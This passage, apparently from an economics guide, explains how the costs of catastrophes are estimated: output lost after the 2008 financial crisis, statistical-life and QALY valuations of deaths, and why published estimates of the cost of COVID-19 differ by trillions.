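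This is a good reply to the claim that most of the loss is an illusion, but a small error in the starting level would still matter. If sustainable output in 2007 was 1 percent lower than actual output, each year's gap shrinks by about $150 billion. Over the roughly thirteen years the Dallas calculation covers, the loss falls by about $2 trillion, which is a third of the lowest estimate and about a seventh of the highest.

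### Would growth have slowed anyway?

The American population was ageing before 2007, and women entering the workforce had boosted growth only until the 1990s. Some of the gap between output and its old trend would therefore have opened even without the crisis. In its 2014 review, the CBO attributed a large part of the gap to trends that predated the recession.

In *The Financial Crisis at 10* (2018), Barnichon, Matthes and Ziegenbein tried to separate the two causes. In 2017 US output was about 12 percentage points below the path that the CBO had projected in 2007. The researchers measured financial stress by how much more companies paid to borrow than the government did, after subtracting compensation for the risk of default. They used only data from 1973 to 2006 to estimate how GDP usually responds when this premium jumps, then simulated the economy without the financial shocks of 2007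 and 2008.

The simulated economy still had a recession, but GDP fell by only 1.5 percent. By the end of 2017, simulated GDP was about 5 points below the CBO's old projection, so the researchers attributed the other 7 points to the crisis. On this estimate, blaming the crisis for the whole 12-point gap overstates its effect by about 70 percent.

The main weakness of the estimate is that it extrapolates from mild financial disruptions to the worst one since the 1930s. A large shock may do proportionally more or less damage than a small one. The approach is still better than attributing all the economic damage after 2007 to the crisis.

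Barnichon and colleagues put the loss at $70,000 for every American. They took 7 percent of GDP per person (about $50,000), or $3,500 a year, and divided it by a 5 percent discount rate. For 300 million people, that is $21 trillion. The calculation assumes that the loss lasts forever and never grows. If the loss grows by 1 percent a year along with income per person, the figure rises to $87,500. If the loss stays constant but ends after twenty years, the figure falls to about $44,000.

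### Do banking crises do lasting damage?

Studies of past crises disagree on whether output recovers. Christina and David Romer, whom Barnichon and colleagues cite, studied developed countries and found that GDP is typically about 9 percentage points lower five years after an extreme financial crisis. Furceri and Mourougane found that past crises reduced potential output by 1.5 to 2.4 percent, and that more severe crises reduced it more. But Papell and Prodan found that output eventually returns to its old path, on average nine years after a crisis begins. Some studies that isolate unexpected changes in financial conditions also find only mild, temporary effects.

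The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, reviewed studies of banking crises in *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (2010), which weighed the costs and benefits of stricter rules for banks. The median discounted loss from a crisis was about 60 percent of a year's output across all comparable studies, but only about 20 percent when researchers treated the effects as temporary. For the United States in 2007, those medians would amount to about $9 trillion and $3 trillion. The committee warned that the studies may overestimate the costs. One possible reason is that crises tend to follow booms, so some countries would have slowed down anyway.

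Lasting damage is also plausible. Companies that can't borrow invest less and may cut research, and some promising start-ups never open. Unemployed workers lose skills. GAO cites a study which found that people who lost their jobs in the 1982 recession still earned 20 percent less on average, fifteen to twenty years later, than workers who had kept theirs. After the 2008 crisis, the share of unemployed Americans who had been looking for work for more than 27 weeks stayed above 40 percent for about three years.

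The evidence suggests that a quick and full recovery is a poor assumption for 2008. Output in 2017 was still far below its pre-crisis path, even after subtracting the part of the shortfall that Barnichon and colleagues attribute to other causes. The evidence for a permanent loss is much weaker, because ten years of data can't distinguish a permanent gap from one that closes over thirty years. The present values of those two losses differ by many trillions of dollars, so a careful estimate would count the loss over a stated period of ten or fifteen years and give the permanent case separately.

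### Why lost wealth does not belong in the total

Wealth fell even more than output. American households lost $16 trillion in net worth, or 24 percent, between the third quarter of 2007 and the first quarter of 2009. Adding most of this loss to lost output would be a mistake.

Suppose a house was worth $300,000 in 2006 and its price then fell by 29 percent, as the average American house price did by mid-2009. The owner is $87,000 poorer. But the house has as many bedrooms as before, and the next buyer pays $87,000 less for it. The country has not lost a house, or even part of one. (An owner who has to sell at the bottom suffers a real loss, but the buyer gets the benefit.)

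A fall in share prices largely reflects lost profits, which are already part of lost output. Share prices can also recover without restoring the lost output. The value of shares in American retirement funds fell from $6.6 trillion at the end of 2007 to $3.9 trillion a year later, then rose to $5.3 trillion by the end of 2011.

HuffPost's *Financial Crisis Cost Tops $22 Trillion, GAO Says* illustrates the mistake. Its headline figure matches the sum of GAO's conditional estimate of $13 trillion in lost output and the $9.1 trillion in home equity households lost between 2005 and 2011. GAO listed the two separately. It also reported economists' warnings that pre-crisis prices may have been a bubble, in which case part of the lost wealth would not have lasted anyway.

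Falling wealth can reduce output, because people who feel poorer spend less and businesses then produce less. An estimate of lost output already includes this effect.

There is a better way to use information about households' finances. People tend to base their spending on the income they expect over many years, so a lasting cut in spending suggests that they expect to be poorer for a long time. Atkinson and colleagues found that consumption per working-age adult, leaving out durable goods such as cars, was 8.4 percent below its old trend. After scaling up to include durable goods, they put the cut at about $5,000 a year. If *c* is that yearly cut, the present value of the income that people expect to lose is

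*c* × (1 + *r*) / *r*

At a discount rate of 3.5 percent, the lost output comes to nearly $150,000 per working-age adult, or about $30 trillion for the country. At 7 percent, it is about half as much.

This calculation is an alternative to the one based on GDP, so adding the two would count the same loss twice. It is also more open to the objection about the credit boom. Families had funded their spending by borrowing against rising house prices, and some of the later fall in spending was a return to what they could afford. Others cut back because banks would no longer lend to them, even if they expected their incomes to recover. For these reasons, Atkinson and colleagues considered the output figure the safer estimate.

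### Checks for any output-loss figure

Readers often don't need to rebuild the model to find the assumption that most affects the estimate. These checks also work for estimates of output lost to a pandemic or a cyberattack, not only to a banking crisis.

- Divide the total by the first year's loss. The answer was 3 for the temporary loss in the example above and 33 for the permanent one. For Haldane's upper figure it is 50. A ratio above about 15 usually means that the researcher has assumed a very long or permanent loss, and the report should defend that assumption.
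- Find the counterfactual and the years behind it. Growth rates taken from a boom exaggerate the loss. A forecast made after the event may already include some of the damage, and then the loss looks too small.
- If the loss is permanent, subtract the growth rate from the discount rate. When the difference is only one or two percentage points, a small change in either rate can double the total.
- Look for other causes. A figure for everything that happened after a crisis is larger than a figure for what the crisis caused, and only the second can justify spending money on prevention.
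- Check what else the total includes. Falling house and share prices, bailouts and losses that a government prevented should not be added to lost output.
- Compare the forecast with what happened. The lower Dallas estimates needed a recovery that had not arrived by 2017, so anyone who quotes them today should say so.

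## Putting a money value on deaths and illness

Lost output misses most of the harm when people die. A retired person's death barely changes GDP, so by that measure an epidemic confined to nursing homes would cost almost nothing. To include deaths in a total, economists must assign them a money value, which they infer from what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying.

### From a small risk to a statistical life

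Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying this year from polluted water, and each would pay up to $100 for a filter that removes the risk. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average the filters would prevent one death. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life (VSL). The life is "statistical" because nobody knows which of the 100,000 people the filters will save. If *w* is the most that someone would pay and *p* is the reduction in their risk of death,

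VSL = *w* / *p*

which here is $100 divided by 0.00001.

The name is misleading, because the VSL is only a rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk. As *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) explains, it is not what a person or a government would pay to prevent a certain death. Someone who pays $100 for the filter would not sell their life for $10 million, and probably could not raise $10 million to save it.

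Adding the VSL to lost output can count some of the loss twice, because what people will pay to stay alive partly reflects the earnings they would lose by dying. The overlap is usually small. A worker who would have earned $80,000 a year for another 20 years loses $1.6 million, a fraction of the VSLs that American agencies use. Hospital bills that an insurer or the government pays are a separate cost, because people have little reason to consider them when deciding what to pay for safety.

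### Evidence from wages and surveys

Much of the evidence on the value of a statistical life (VSL) comes from pay in dangerous jobs. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers a year and pays $1,000 more. Workers who take the riskier job accept $1,000 for the extra risk, which implies a VSL of $10 million. Real jobs and workers differ in many other ways, so researchers use statistical models to separate the extra pay for risk from the effects of factors such as education, experience and union membership.

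The results of wage studies can depend heavily on the model. An Australian study summarised in the OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation* produced values from 9.7 million to 34.9 million Australian dollars for the same workers. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries that does economic research for its members.) Wage studies also cover only people of working age, and mostly accidental deaths. If workers don't know how dangerous their jobs are, their wages are a poor measure of how they value the risk.

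The alternative is to ask people. A survey might describe a city of 10,000 inhabitants where a new regulation would prevent one death a year, then ask whether the respondent would vote for it at a cost of $500. By varying the cost between respondents, researchers can estimate the average amount people would pay. Surveys can include retired people and ask about cancer or pollution, but respondents don't actually have to pay.

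Respondents may also struggle with tiny probabilities, so good surveys check whether the amount they would pay rises with the size of the risk. If people valued risks in proportion to their size, they would pay nearly three times as much to remove a 3-in-10,000 risk of death as a 1-in-10,000 risk. If they would pay $100 in both cases, the first answer implies a value of a statistical life of about $333,000 and the second implies $1 million.

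The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* combines more than 4,000 estimates, from 277 studies in 49 countries, of how much people value reducing the risk of death. According to the OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, surveys that ask people directly what they would pay gave values about $2 million lower than wage studies, while surveys that ask people to choose between packages of risks and costs gave values similar to those from wage studies. Neither surveys nor wage studies are clearly better evidence. Published estimates may cluster too closely because researchers and journals sometimes reject results that look implausible.

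### The values American agencies use

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a VSL of $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) report *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million for deaths in 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. HHS started from a review of studies with a midpoint of $9.0 million in 2013, then adjusted for inflation and rising real incomes.

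About 71,000 American deaths amount to a trillion-dollar loss at the central HHS value, about 152,000 at the low value, and about 47,000 at the high value. Cutler and Summers used $7 million per death for COVID-19, which is close to the low HHS value.

Official values can also change abruptly. New Zealand's transport agency raised its VSL from 5 million New Zealand dollars in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, according to the introduction to the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*. This multiplied the estimated loss from each death by two and a half, though the harm was the same, so comparisons between disasters should use the same VSL for both.

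### Counting years instead of deaths

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the same for every death, regardless of the victim's age. Economists can instead value the years of life that each victim loses. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) calculates the value of a year by dividing its VSL of $14.1 million by the discounted remaining life expectancy of a 40-year-old, roughly the average age in the studies behind the VSL. A 40-year-old American can expect to live 40.7 more years. Discounting later years at 3 percent reduces this to the equivalent of 23.1 years today, so each year of life is worth about $611,000.

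A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) also accounts for health. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with a serious illness might count as 0.7. Because most people are not in perfect health, a 40-year-old has fewer QALYs left than years. After discounting, the total is 19.5 QALYs. Dividing the same VSL by this smaller number gives a higher value, $726,000 per QALY.

QALYs can be used to value illness as well as death. If a disease reduces someone's quality of life from 1 to 0.65 for ten years, they lose 3.5 QALYs. At $500,000 per QALY, the loss is $1.75 million before discounting. The result depends heavily on the value assigned to a healthy year. In their *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”*, Cutler and Summers used $100,000 to estimate the cost of anxiety and depression, so a loss of 0.2 QALYs came to $20,000. At the current HHS value, the same loss would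 come to about $145,000.

The choice between deaths and years can change a total by trillions. Suppose a catastrophe kills one million people:

- At $10 million per death, the loss is $10 trillion.
- If each victim loses ten years of life, and each year is worth $500,000, the loss is $5 million per death and $5 trillion in total. (Discounting the later years at 3 percent would reduce it to about $4.3 trillion.)

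A VSL of $10 million is consistent with a life-year value of $500,000 for a typical person with 20 discounted years left. The second total is lower because the victims had only half as long to live as that typical person.

Counting life-years can also raise the estimated loss. A child who would have lived another 70 years loses about 29 discounted years. At HHS's value of $611,000 per life-year, that loss is worth nearly $18 million, which is more than HHS's VSL. The estimated loss from a disease that mainly killed children would therefore be higher with this method than with the VSL.

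A higher discount rate raises the loss for older victims here, although it normally makes future losses smaller. At 7 percent, a 40-year-old has only 13.7 discounted years left, so each year is worth $1.03 million. The loss of ten years then comes to more than $7 million, compared with a little over $5 million at 3 percent.

The Institute for Progress's *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022) argues that a flat value per death is appropriate when nobody knows who will die, and uses QALYs for COVID-19 because the victims' ages were known by then. This rule is sensible if a year of life is worth the same at every age, but the evidence on that is mixed. Bishop and colleagues' study of American house prices, summarised by the OECD, found that 67-year-olds paid less than $3,453 a year for a 0.1-percentage-point cut in their risk of death, and 87-year-olds less than $629. Dividing these amounts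 by the cut in risk gives a VSL that falls steeply with age, from below $3.5 million at 67 to below $0.7 million at 87. Other studies find that older people value each remaining year more than younger adults do, in which case a constant value per year would understate the loss when old people die.

Governments have struggled to use different values for different ages. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency reduced the VSL by 37 percent for people over 70, and after heavy criticism Congress banned federal agencies from making such adjustments. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew 2024 guidance that it said had double-counted children's lives (CPSC 2026). The OECD recommends using the same VSL at every age. For a catastrophe whose victims are mostly old or mostly young, an estimate should give totals both with and without age adjustments, so that readers can see how much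 the choice affects the result.

### Carrying values to poorer countries

Most poor countries have few reliable studies of their own, so economists start from a value for a richer country and adjust it for income:

*V*₂ = *V*₁ × (*Y*₂ / *Y*₁)ᵉ

*V*₁ and *Y*₁ are the VSL and income per person in the richer country, and *V*₂ and *Y*₂ are those in the poorer one. The exponent *e* is the income elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 1, people in both countries would give up the same share of their income for the same reduction in risk, while with a higher elasticity, those in the poorer country would give up a smaller share.

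Suppose the richer country has a VSL of $10 million and an income of $80,000 per person, and the poorer country has an income of $8,000. The table shows how the result changes with the elasticity.

| Elasticity | VSL in the poorer country | Deaths there that amount to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $1.58 million | 630,000 |
| 1 | $1 million | 1 million |
| 1.2 | $630,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1.5 | $316,000 | 3.2 million |

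Robinson and colleagues report that recent reviews generally recommend an income elasticity of about 0.8 between rich countries and 1.0 to 1.2 for poorer ones. An elasticity above 1 means that the value placed on reducing the risk of death falls proportionally more than income does. This is plausible because people with little money must spend most of it on food and shelter. The OECD's estimates are mostly at or slightly above 1 overall, but range from 1.16 to 2.14 among low- and middle-income countries.

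The starting value matters too. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) proposes starting from an American VSL of $9.6 million for every country. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* instead uses separate starting values for rich and poor countries. For Tanzania, its method gives about $240,000 with an elasticity of 1 and $127,000 with an elasticity of 1.5. Using two starting values also creates an odd jump between the groups, since a country with a GDP of $13,485 per person would get a VSL of $1.7 million in the high-income group and $1.1 million in the other.

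### Does this price poor people's lives lower?

The OECD's value of a statistical life (VSL) is $8.5 million for the United States and $240,000 for Tanzania, so one American death counts as much as about 35 Tanzanian deaths. Losses would reach a trillion dollars with roughly 118,000 deaths in the United States or more than 4 million in Tanzania. Many people find this offensive, and within the United States, government agencies use the same VSL for rich and poor Americans.

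One reply is that the lower value protects poor people from spending they would not choose. At a VSL of $10 million, a 1-in-10,000 reduction in the risk of death is worth $1,000. In some countries that is most of a year's income. A government that taxed people $1,000 each for this small reduction would leave them unable to buy food, and spending less on a clinic might save far more lives.

This argument is good when the people at risk also pay for the precaution, but much weaker when someone else creates the risk. If a company in a rich country could prevent an accident that would kill people in Tanzania, the victims' small budgets are a poor reason for the company to spend less on preventing it.

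A single global value avoids valuing deaths differently from country to country. The OECD's global value, weighted by population, is $2.7 million per death. The OECD uses national values by default, but suggests that a common value may suit a policy that affects several countries, such as one on climate change.

When deaths are spread evenly across countries, replacing national values of a statistical life (VSLs) with one global value changes the distribution of a loss more than its size. For example, if a richer country has a VSL of $8 million and a poorer country with the same population has a VSL of $2 million, their average is $5 million. If a million people die in each, the total loss is $10 trillion with either the national values or the average. If all two million deaths are in the poorer country, the loss is $4 trillion with national values and $10 trillion with the average.

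But a common value would put an American death at less than a third of the OECD's figure for the United States, even though Americans are willing to pay more for safety. Using the American value everywhere would avoid that, but the total would no longer represent what people in most countries would pay.

Some economists prefer to give more weight to a dollar lost by a poor person. If the weight were inversely proportional to income, a dollar in the poorer country in the table's example would count ten times as much as one in the richer country. With an elasticity of 1, the poorer country's $1 million VSL would then count as $10 million, the same as the richer country's. A consistent estimate would also multiply the poorer country's lost wages and the value of its destroyed houses by ten. The OECD finds no agreement on whether to use such weights or how to set them.

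National values are more useful when a country is deciding how to spend its own budget, but a single value is easier to defend for judging the harm of a global catastrophe, provided the estimate also shows how many people died and where. OHE's *What is a life worth in climate policy?* found values from about $0.6 million to more than $13 million in a review of climate studies, and recommends that analysts state and justify their choice.

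### When a large share of a population could die

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is estimated from small risks of death, typically around 1 in 10,000. A VSL of $14.1 million means that the average American would pay $1,410 to remove a risk of that size. If the payment rose in proportion to the risk, they would pay $141,000 to remove a 1-in-100 risk and $1.41 million to remove a 1-in-10 risk. Most people could not raise $1.41 million, so the amount they can pay per unit of risk has to fall as the risk grows.

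Asking how much money people would accept to bear the risk has the opposite problem, because many would demand far more than $1.41 million to accept a 1-in-10 chance of death, and some would refuse any amount. In theory, the two questions should have similar answers for tiny risks, but for large ones the answers can differ so much that the VSL no longer provides a meaningful price.

A catastrophe can kill a large share of a population and still pose only a small risk to each person beforehand. Suppose a disease could kill a tenth of Americans, or 34 million people, and a programme reduces the chance of this by 1 in 1,000. Each person's risk of death falls by 1 in 10,000, which is within the range of risks that researchers have studied. At $14.1 million per death, that reduction is worth $1,410 per person, or about $480 billion in total. Valuing all 34 million deaths at the same rate gives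 $480 trillion, which is about fifteen years of US output and more than anyone could pay. But multiplying that sum by the 1 in 1,000 reduction in probability gives the same $480 billion.

If the programme instead reduces the chance by 20 percentage points, each person's risk falls by 2 points. The same method then gives an estimate that each person would pay $282,000, about three years of output per person, which is no longer credible even though the disease is the same.

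Even when the change in risk is small, the VSL may miss part of the harm. A worker who accepts a dangerous job can expect that if they die, their family will survive and hospitals and schools will keep running. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population could also kill the worker's family and close the hospitals and schools. People might pay more to avoid it than to avoid the same personal risk of dying in a car accident, but there is little evidence either way. In one of the OECD's models, studies of disaster risk gave values about $2 million higher than studies of job risk, with a confidence interval from $4.5 million lower to $8.6 million higher.

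Mass deaths also make double counting more serious. If a tenth of the workforce dies, much of the lost output is what those workers would have produced and partly consumed themselves, and their VSLs already include that consumption. If the catastrophe also halves the survivors' incomes, the income formula with an elasticity of 1 halves the value assigned to each later death. Human extinction raises additional problems because it also prevents future generations from existing.

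### Reporting deaths and dollars separately

For these reasons, an estimate should report deaths and economic losses separately when a catastrophe kills a large share of a population, when the victims live in countries with very different incomes, or when the dollar value assigned to a life determines most of the total. Suppose an event kills 200,000 Americans and costs $300 billion in lost output. The total ranges from $1.6 trillion with HHS's low value per life to $4.6 trillion with its high value. Readers who disagree about that value can still agree on the number of deaths and the lost output.

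A single total is more useful for comparing a precaution's benefits with its costs. Leaving deaths out of that comparison can make a worthwhile precaution look wasteful. The OECD cites a review of 115 major US regulations in which reductions in the risk of death accounted for 70 percent of the benefits. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* criticises the EPA for leaving money values for health benefits out of its analyses of air-pollution rules. The EPA still has to weigh money against lives when it decides how strict those rules should be, but it does so without stating what value it puts on a life.

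Decision-makers can make that rate explicit without first agreeing on a VSL. If a precaution costs $2 billion, prevents $500 million in economic losses and is expected to save 300 lives, its net cost is $1.5 billion, or $5 million per life saved. Anyone who values preventing a death at more than $5 million should support it, including anyone who accepts even the lowest HHS value.

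## Why estimates of the cost of COVID-19 differ by trillions

Published estimates of the cost of COVID-19 include $8.5 trillion for the world and about $16 trillion for the United States alone. The estimates cover different years and include different harms, and most are forecasts made in the first two years of the pandemic. The $16 trillion estimate is the easiest to break into its parts because Cutler and Summers published every step of the calculation.

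### How Cutler and Summers reached $16 trillion

Cutler and Summers's *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* appeared in the medical journal JAMA in October 2020, when the disease had killed about 200,000 Americans. The paper adds up the costs of lost output, deaths, long-term illness and mental illness.

The estimate of lost output adds up the yearly gaps between two CBO forecasts of real GDP, one from January 2020 and one from July. For 2020, the January forecast was $19.5 trillion and the July forecast was $18.0 trillion, a gap of $1.5 trillion. The gap shrinks to about $0.25 trillion by 2030. The total is $7.6 trillion, of which only $2.7 trillion falls in 2020 and 2021.

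The CBO's figures are in 2012 dollars, and Cutler and Summers did not discount the later years. Converting to 2020 prices would raise the total by about 14 percent, and discounting at 3 percent a year would lower it by about 9 percent, so the two adjustments would nearly cancel out.

Using GDP without adjusting for inflation would have made a much bigger difference. *CBO Releases New Economic Projections*, by CRFB, a group that monitors the federal budget, shows that the same July forecast put GDP $17.5 trillion lower in current dollars. Most of the extra $10 trillion comes from lower prices, which the CBO also expected. If prices and wages both end up 3 percent lower than expected, people can buy the same goods with fewer dollars, so they lose nothing.

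Cutler and Summers based their estimate of the cost of deaths on the 190,000 deaths that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had recorded by late September 2020. About 5,000 people were dying each week, and they assumed that this would continue for another year, bringing the total to 450,000. They then added 40 percent because deaths from other causes had also risen. This gave them 625,000 deaths, which they valued at $7 million each, or $4.4 trillion in total.

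The estimate for long-term illness relies on data from survivors of SARS, a related disease that spread in 2003. About a third of those who had been severely ill suffered lasting complications. Applying that share to a forecast 3.2 million severe cases of COVID-19 gives roughly a million people with lasting damage. Cutler and Summers assumed that each would lose 35 percent of their quality of life, as people with chronic lung disease do, and valued each person's loss at 35 percent of $7 million, which comes to $2.6 trillion in total.

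"The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus" bases its estimate of mental health losses on surveys of US adults. The share with symptoms of anxiety or depression rose from 11 percent in early 2019 to 41 percent in July 2020, an increase of 79 million people. Valuing the loss at $20,000 per person for one year gives a total of $1.6 trillion. The two percentages come from different surveys, so part of the increase may be due to differences between the surveys.

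The four parts add up to $16.1 trillion. (Adding the rounded figures gives the $16.2 trillion in the earlier table of events.)

A public reproduction of the calculation confirmed the total but questioned three inputs:

- Cutler and Summers multiplied the severe cases so far by 2.5 to forecast the eventual number, but their own death figures imply about 2.4. Correcting this takes off about $0.1 trillion.
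- They assumed 263 million American adults, while a Census Bureau survey found 251 million. The smaller number takes off a little less than $0.1 trillion.
- The CDC later raised its count of deaths up to September 2020, which increases the total.

These changes are tiny beside a total of $16 trillion. The forecasts turned out to be much further off.

### A similar total with different components

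In April 2022 the Institute for Progress, a think tank, repeated the estimate with newer data and again found a total of about $16 trillion, with a range of $10 trillion to $22 trillion. The table compares the components, in trillions of dollars.

| Component | Cutler and Summers | Institute for Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | 7.6 | 1.3–2.4 |
| Cost of relief programmes | Not counted | 1.0–1.9 |
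| Lost schooling | Not counted | 0.8–1.7 |
| Deaths | 4.4 | 3.3–6.5 |
| Long-term illness | 2.6 | 0.8–2.9 |
| Mental illness | 1.6 | 2.3–6.3 |
| Total | 16.1 | 9.5–21.7 |

The totals are similar mostly by coincidence. The estimate of lost output fell by more than $5 trillion, but relief programmes and schooling added about $3 trillion, and the mental-health estimate also rose by about $3 trillion.

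The estimate of lost output fell mainly because the economy recovered faster than the CBO had expected, which the Institute for Progress attributes partly to government stimulus. By 2022 the CBO expected the shortfalls from 2020 to 2024 to add up to 5.8 percent of one year's GDP, or $1.3 trillion. The higher figure of $2.4 trillion comes from assuming that without the pandemic the economy would have stayed 1 percent above its potential, as in 2019. The estimate also fell because it covers a shorter period, since $2.2 trillion of the original $7.6 trillion was for the years after 2024.

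Measuring losses against potential output can miss damage to potential output itself, as it did after 2008. This problem seems minor for COVID-19, since by 2023 US output was roughly back on the path that the CBO had forecast before the pandemic.

More people died than Cutler and Summers expected. The Institute for Progress used 1.1 million to 1.4 million deaths, roughly twice as many. At $7 million each, those deaths would amount to a loss of $7.7 trillion to $9.8 trillion. The Institute's figure is lower because it counts years of healthy life lost, and the average victim had only an estimated 10 to 14 years left, which comes to $3 million to $4.6 million per death.

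The two estimates of long-term illness differ greatly in the number of people affected and the loss per person. In the first, about a million people each suffer a loss worth nearly $2.5 million. In the second, 15 million to 53 million people have long COVID, and the average case costs $55,000.

Mental illness is the least reliable component. The Institute for Progress used a review that found 60 million to 160 million additional cases of anxiety, depression and eating problems, each lasting two years. It valued each case at $20,000 a year, as Cutler and Summers had, which is 0.2 of a healthy year valued at $100,000. But it valued a healthy year at $500,000 when it estimated the cost of deaths. At that value, each case of mental illness would cost $100,000 a year, and the mental-health total would be $12 trillion to $32 trillion.

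Mental illness seems unlikely to have done more harm than the deaths, lost output and missed schooling combined. Perhaps the typical case was much milder than a loss of 0.2 suggests. If a healthy year is worth $500,000, a loss of $20,000 per year of symptoms equals about two weeks of full health, which may be too little for serious depression. Excluding mental illness, the estimate would be about $7 trillion to $15 trillion.

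A third American estimate is almost as large, though it includes only lost output. *COVID-19’s Total Cost to the U.S. Economy Will Reach $14 Trillion* (The Conversation, 2023), by researchers at the University of Southern California, estimates that the United States would produce $103 trillion between 2020 and 2023, compared with $117 trillion without the pandemic.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with national statistics. The CBO's January 2020 forecast for the same four years adds up to about $91 trillion in 2020 dollars. Reaching $117 trillion would have required growth of about 12 percent a year. The USC estimate also implies an average shortfall of 12 percent over the four years, which is implausible. In 2020, the worst year, output fell 3.5 percent when the CBO had expected it to grow by about 2 percent, a shortfall of less than 6 percent. The $14 trillion is therefore a poor estimate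 of lost GDP.

### Where the world totals come from

The United Nations published one of the first estimates of the global loss in May 2020. Its *World Economic Situation and Prospects as of mid-2020* (2020) forecast that world output over 2020 and 2021 would be nearly $8.5 trillion lower than the UN had forecast in January. The estimate is in 2015 dollars and does not include a value for deaths or illness.

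The forecast assumed that lockdowns would slow the disease by the end of June 2020 and that most countries would then gradually reopen. The United Nations also described a scenario with a second wave of infections, in which output would fall by 4.9 percent in 2020 and grow by only 0.5 percent in 2021. Measured against the same January forecast, that scenario implies a loss of about $14 trillion. The United Nations' optimistic scenario implies a loss of about $4 trillion.

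The IMF revised its own estimate several times. According to The Brussels Times' *Global GDP could be slashed by $22 trillion between 2020 and 2025*, the IMF estimated in June 2020 that the world would lose more than $12 trillion in 2020 and 2021. In January 2021 it projected a loss of $22 trillion for the six years to 2025. A year later, Euronews (2022) reported a much lower IMF forecast of $12.5 trillion for the period to 2024, which the IMF was about to raise.

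Five days later, the IMF's first deputy managing director, Gopinath (2022), gave a new estimate in *A Disrupted Global Recovery*: a loss of close to $13.8 trillion through 2024, relative to pre-pandemic forecasts. This appears to be the source of Agarwal's $13.8 trillion for 2020 to 2024. Agarwal cites a 2021 paper for it, but the IMF was still using $12.5 trillion in January 2022.

The $13.8 trillion is partly a forecast, because three of the five years it covers were still to come when the IMF published it. Agarwal also relies on forecasts, measuring each country's loss by comparing the IMF's projections from autumn 2019 with those from autumn 2021. The early cut-off has the advantage of excluding the effects of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but it also excludes anything later that made the recovery faster or slower than the IMF expected.

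The table sets the estimates side by side. All the world totals cover output only.

| Estimate | Area | Period | Components | Counterfactual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutler and Summers | United States | Output to 2030, new deaths and illness to autumn 2021 | Output, deaths, long-term illness, mental illness | CBO forecast of January 2020 for output | $16.1 trillion |
| Institute for Progress | United States | Output to 2024, health effects of the whole pandemic | The same four, plus relief programmes and schooling | Potential output, or 1 percent above it | $10–22 trillion |
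| The Conversation | United States | 2020–2023 | Output | USC model of an economy without the pandemic | $14 trillion |
| United Nations | World | 2020–2021 | Output | UN forecast of January 2020 | $8.5 trillion |
| IMF in June 2020, via The Brussels Times | World | 2020–2021 | Output | IMF forecast from before the pandemic | Above $12 trillion |
| IMF in January 2021, via The Brussels Times | World | 2020–2025 | Output | IMF forecast from before the pandemic | $22 trillion |
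| Gopinath | World | 2020–2024 | Output | IMF forecast from before the pandemic | $13.8 trillion |

The American total of $16.1 trillion includes deaths and illness as well as output losses up to 2030, while the world total of $13.8 trillion includes only output losses up to 2024. For the five years covered by the world total, the Institute for Progress estimates American output losses of $1.3 trillion to $2.4 trillion, or 9 to 17 percent of the world's loss.

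That is less than the American share of world output, about a quarter. Agarwal attributes nearly two-thirds of the world's loss to low- and middle-income countries. Gopinath expected rich countries to return to their earlier trend in 2022 and several poorer ones to fall behind for years.

Including deaths would at least double the world total. Gopinath reported 5.5 million deaths by January 2022. Valued at the OECD's global figure of $2.7 million per death, they add about $15 trillion. The World Health Organization later estimated that nearly 15 million more people than normal had died in 2020 and 2021, which would raise the loss from deaths to about $40 trillion.

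### Separating the virus from the restrictions

All these estimates compare a world with the pandemic to a world without it, so they do not show how much of the loss came from government restrictions.

Suppose a town's restaurants normally take in $100,000 a week. An outbreak frightens customers into staying home, and revenue falls to $40,000. The mayor then closes every dining room, and revenue falls to $30,000, all from takeaway orders. The outbreak has cost the restaurants $70,000 a week, but the closure order accounts for only $10,000 of that. Someone who assumed that business would have been normal without the order would attribute the whole $70,000 to the order.

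*Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) tried to separate the effect of legal restrictions from that of voluntary caution in the United States. It compared visits to similar businesses in the same commuting area, some under a shelter-in-place order and others just across a boundary where no order applied. Visits fell by more than 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only about 7 of those points. The decline began before the orders and was larger in counties with more deaths. Customers also moved from busy shops to quieter ones, which suggests they feared infection.

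Visits also recovered only modestly when states lifted their orders. The same researchers later examined two more periods, and the Becker Friedman Institute's *Research Update Drivers of Economic Decline* reports that the orders still had a modest effect.

This is good evidence about shops and restaurants, but it doesn't settle the effect on GDP, because a factory closure hardly shows up in customer visits. Comparing neighbouring places also misses any effect that reaches both sides of the boundary, such as a governor's announcement that frightens everyone in the area.

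In *Mandatory business closures drove the economic decline during COVID-19 pandemic* (2023), the USC researchers reached the opposite conclusion, using a model that attributes most of the damage to closures. The model would overstate the effect of closure orders if it assumes that closed businesses would otherwise have had their usual customers. Its implausible total is another reason for caution.

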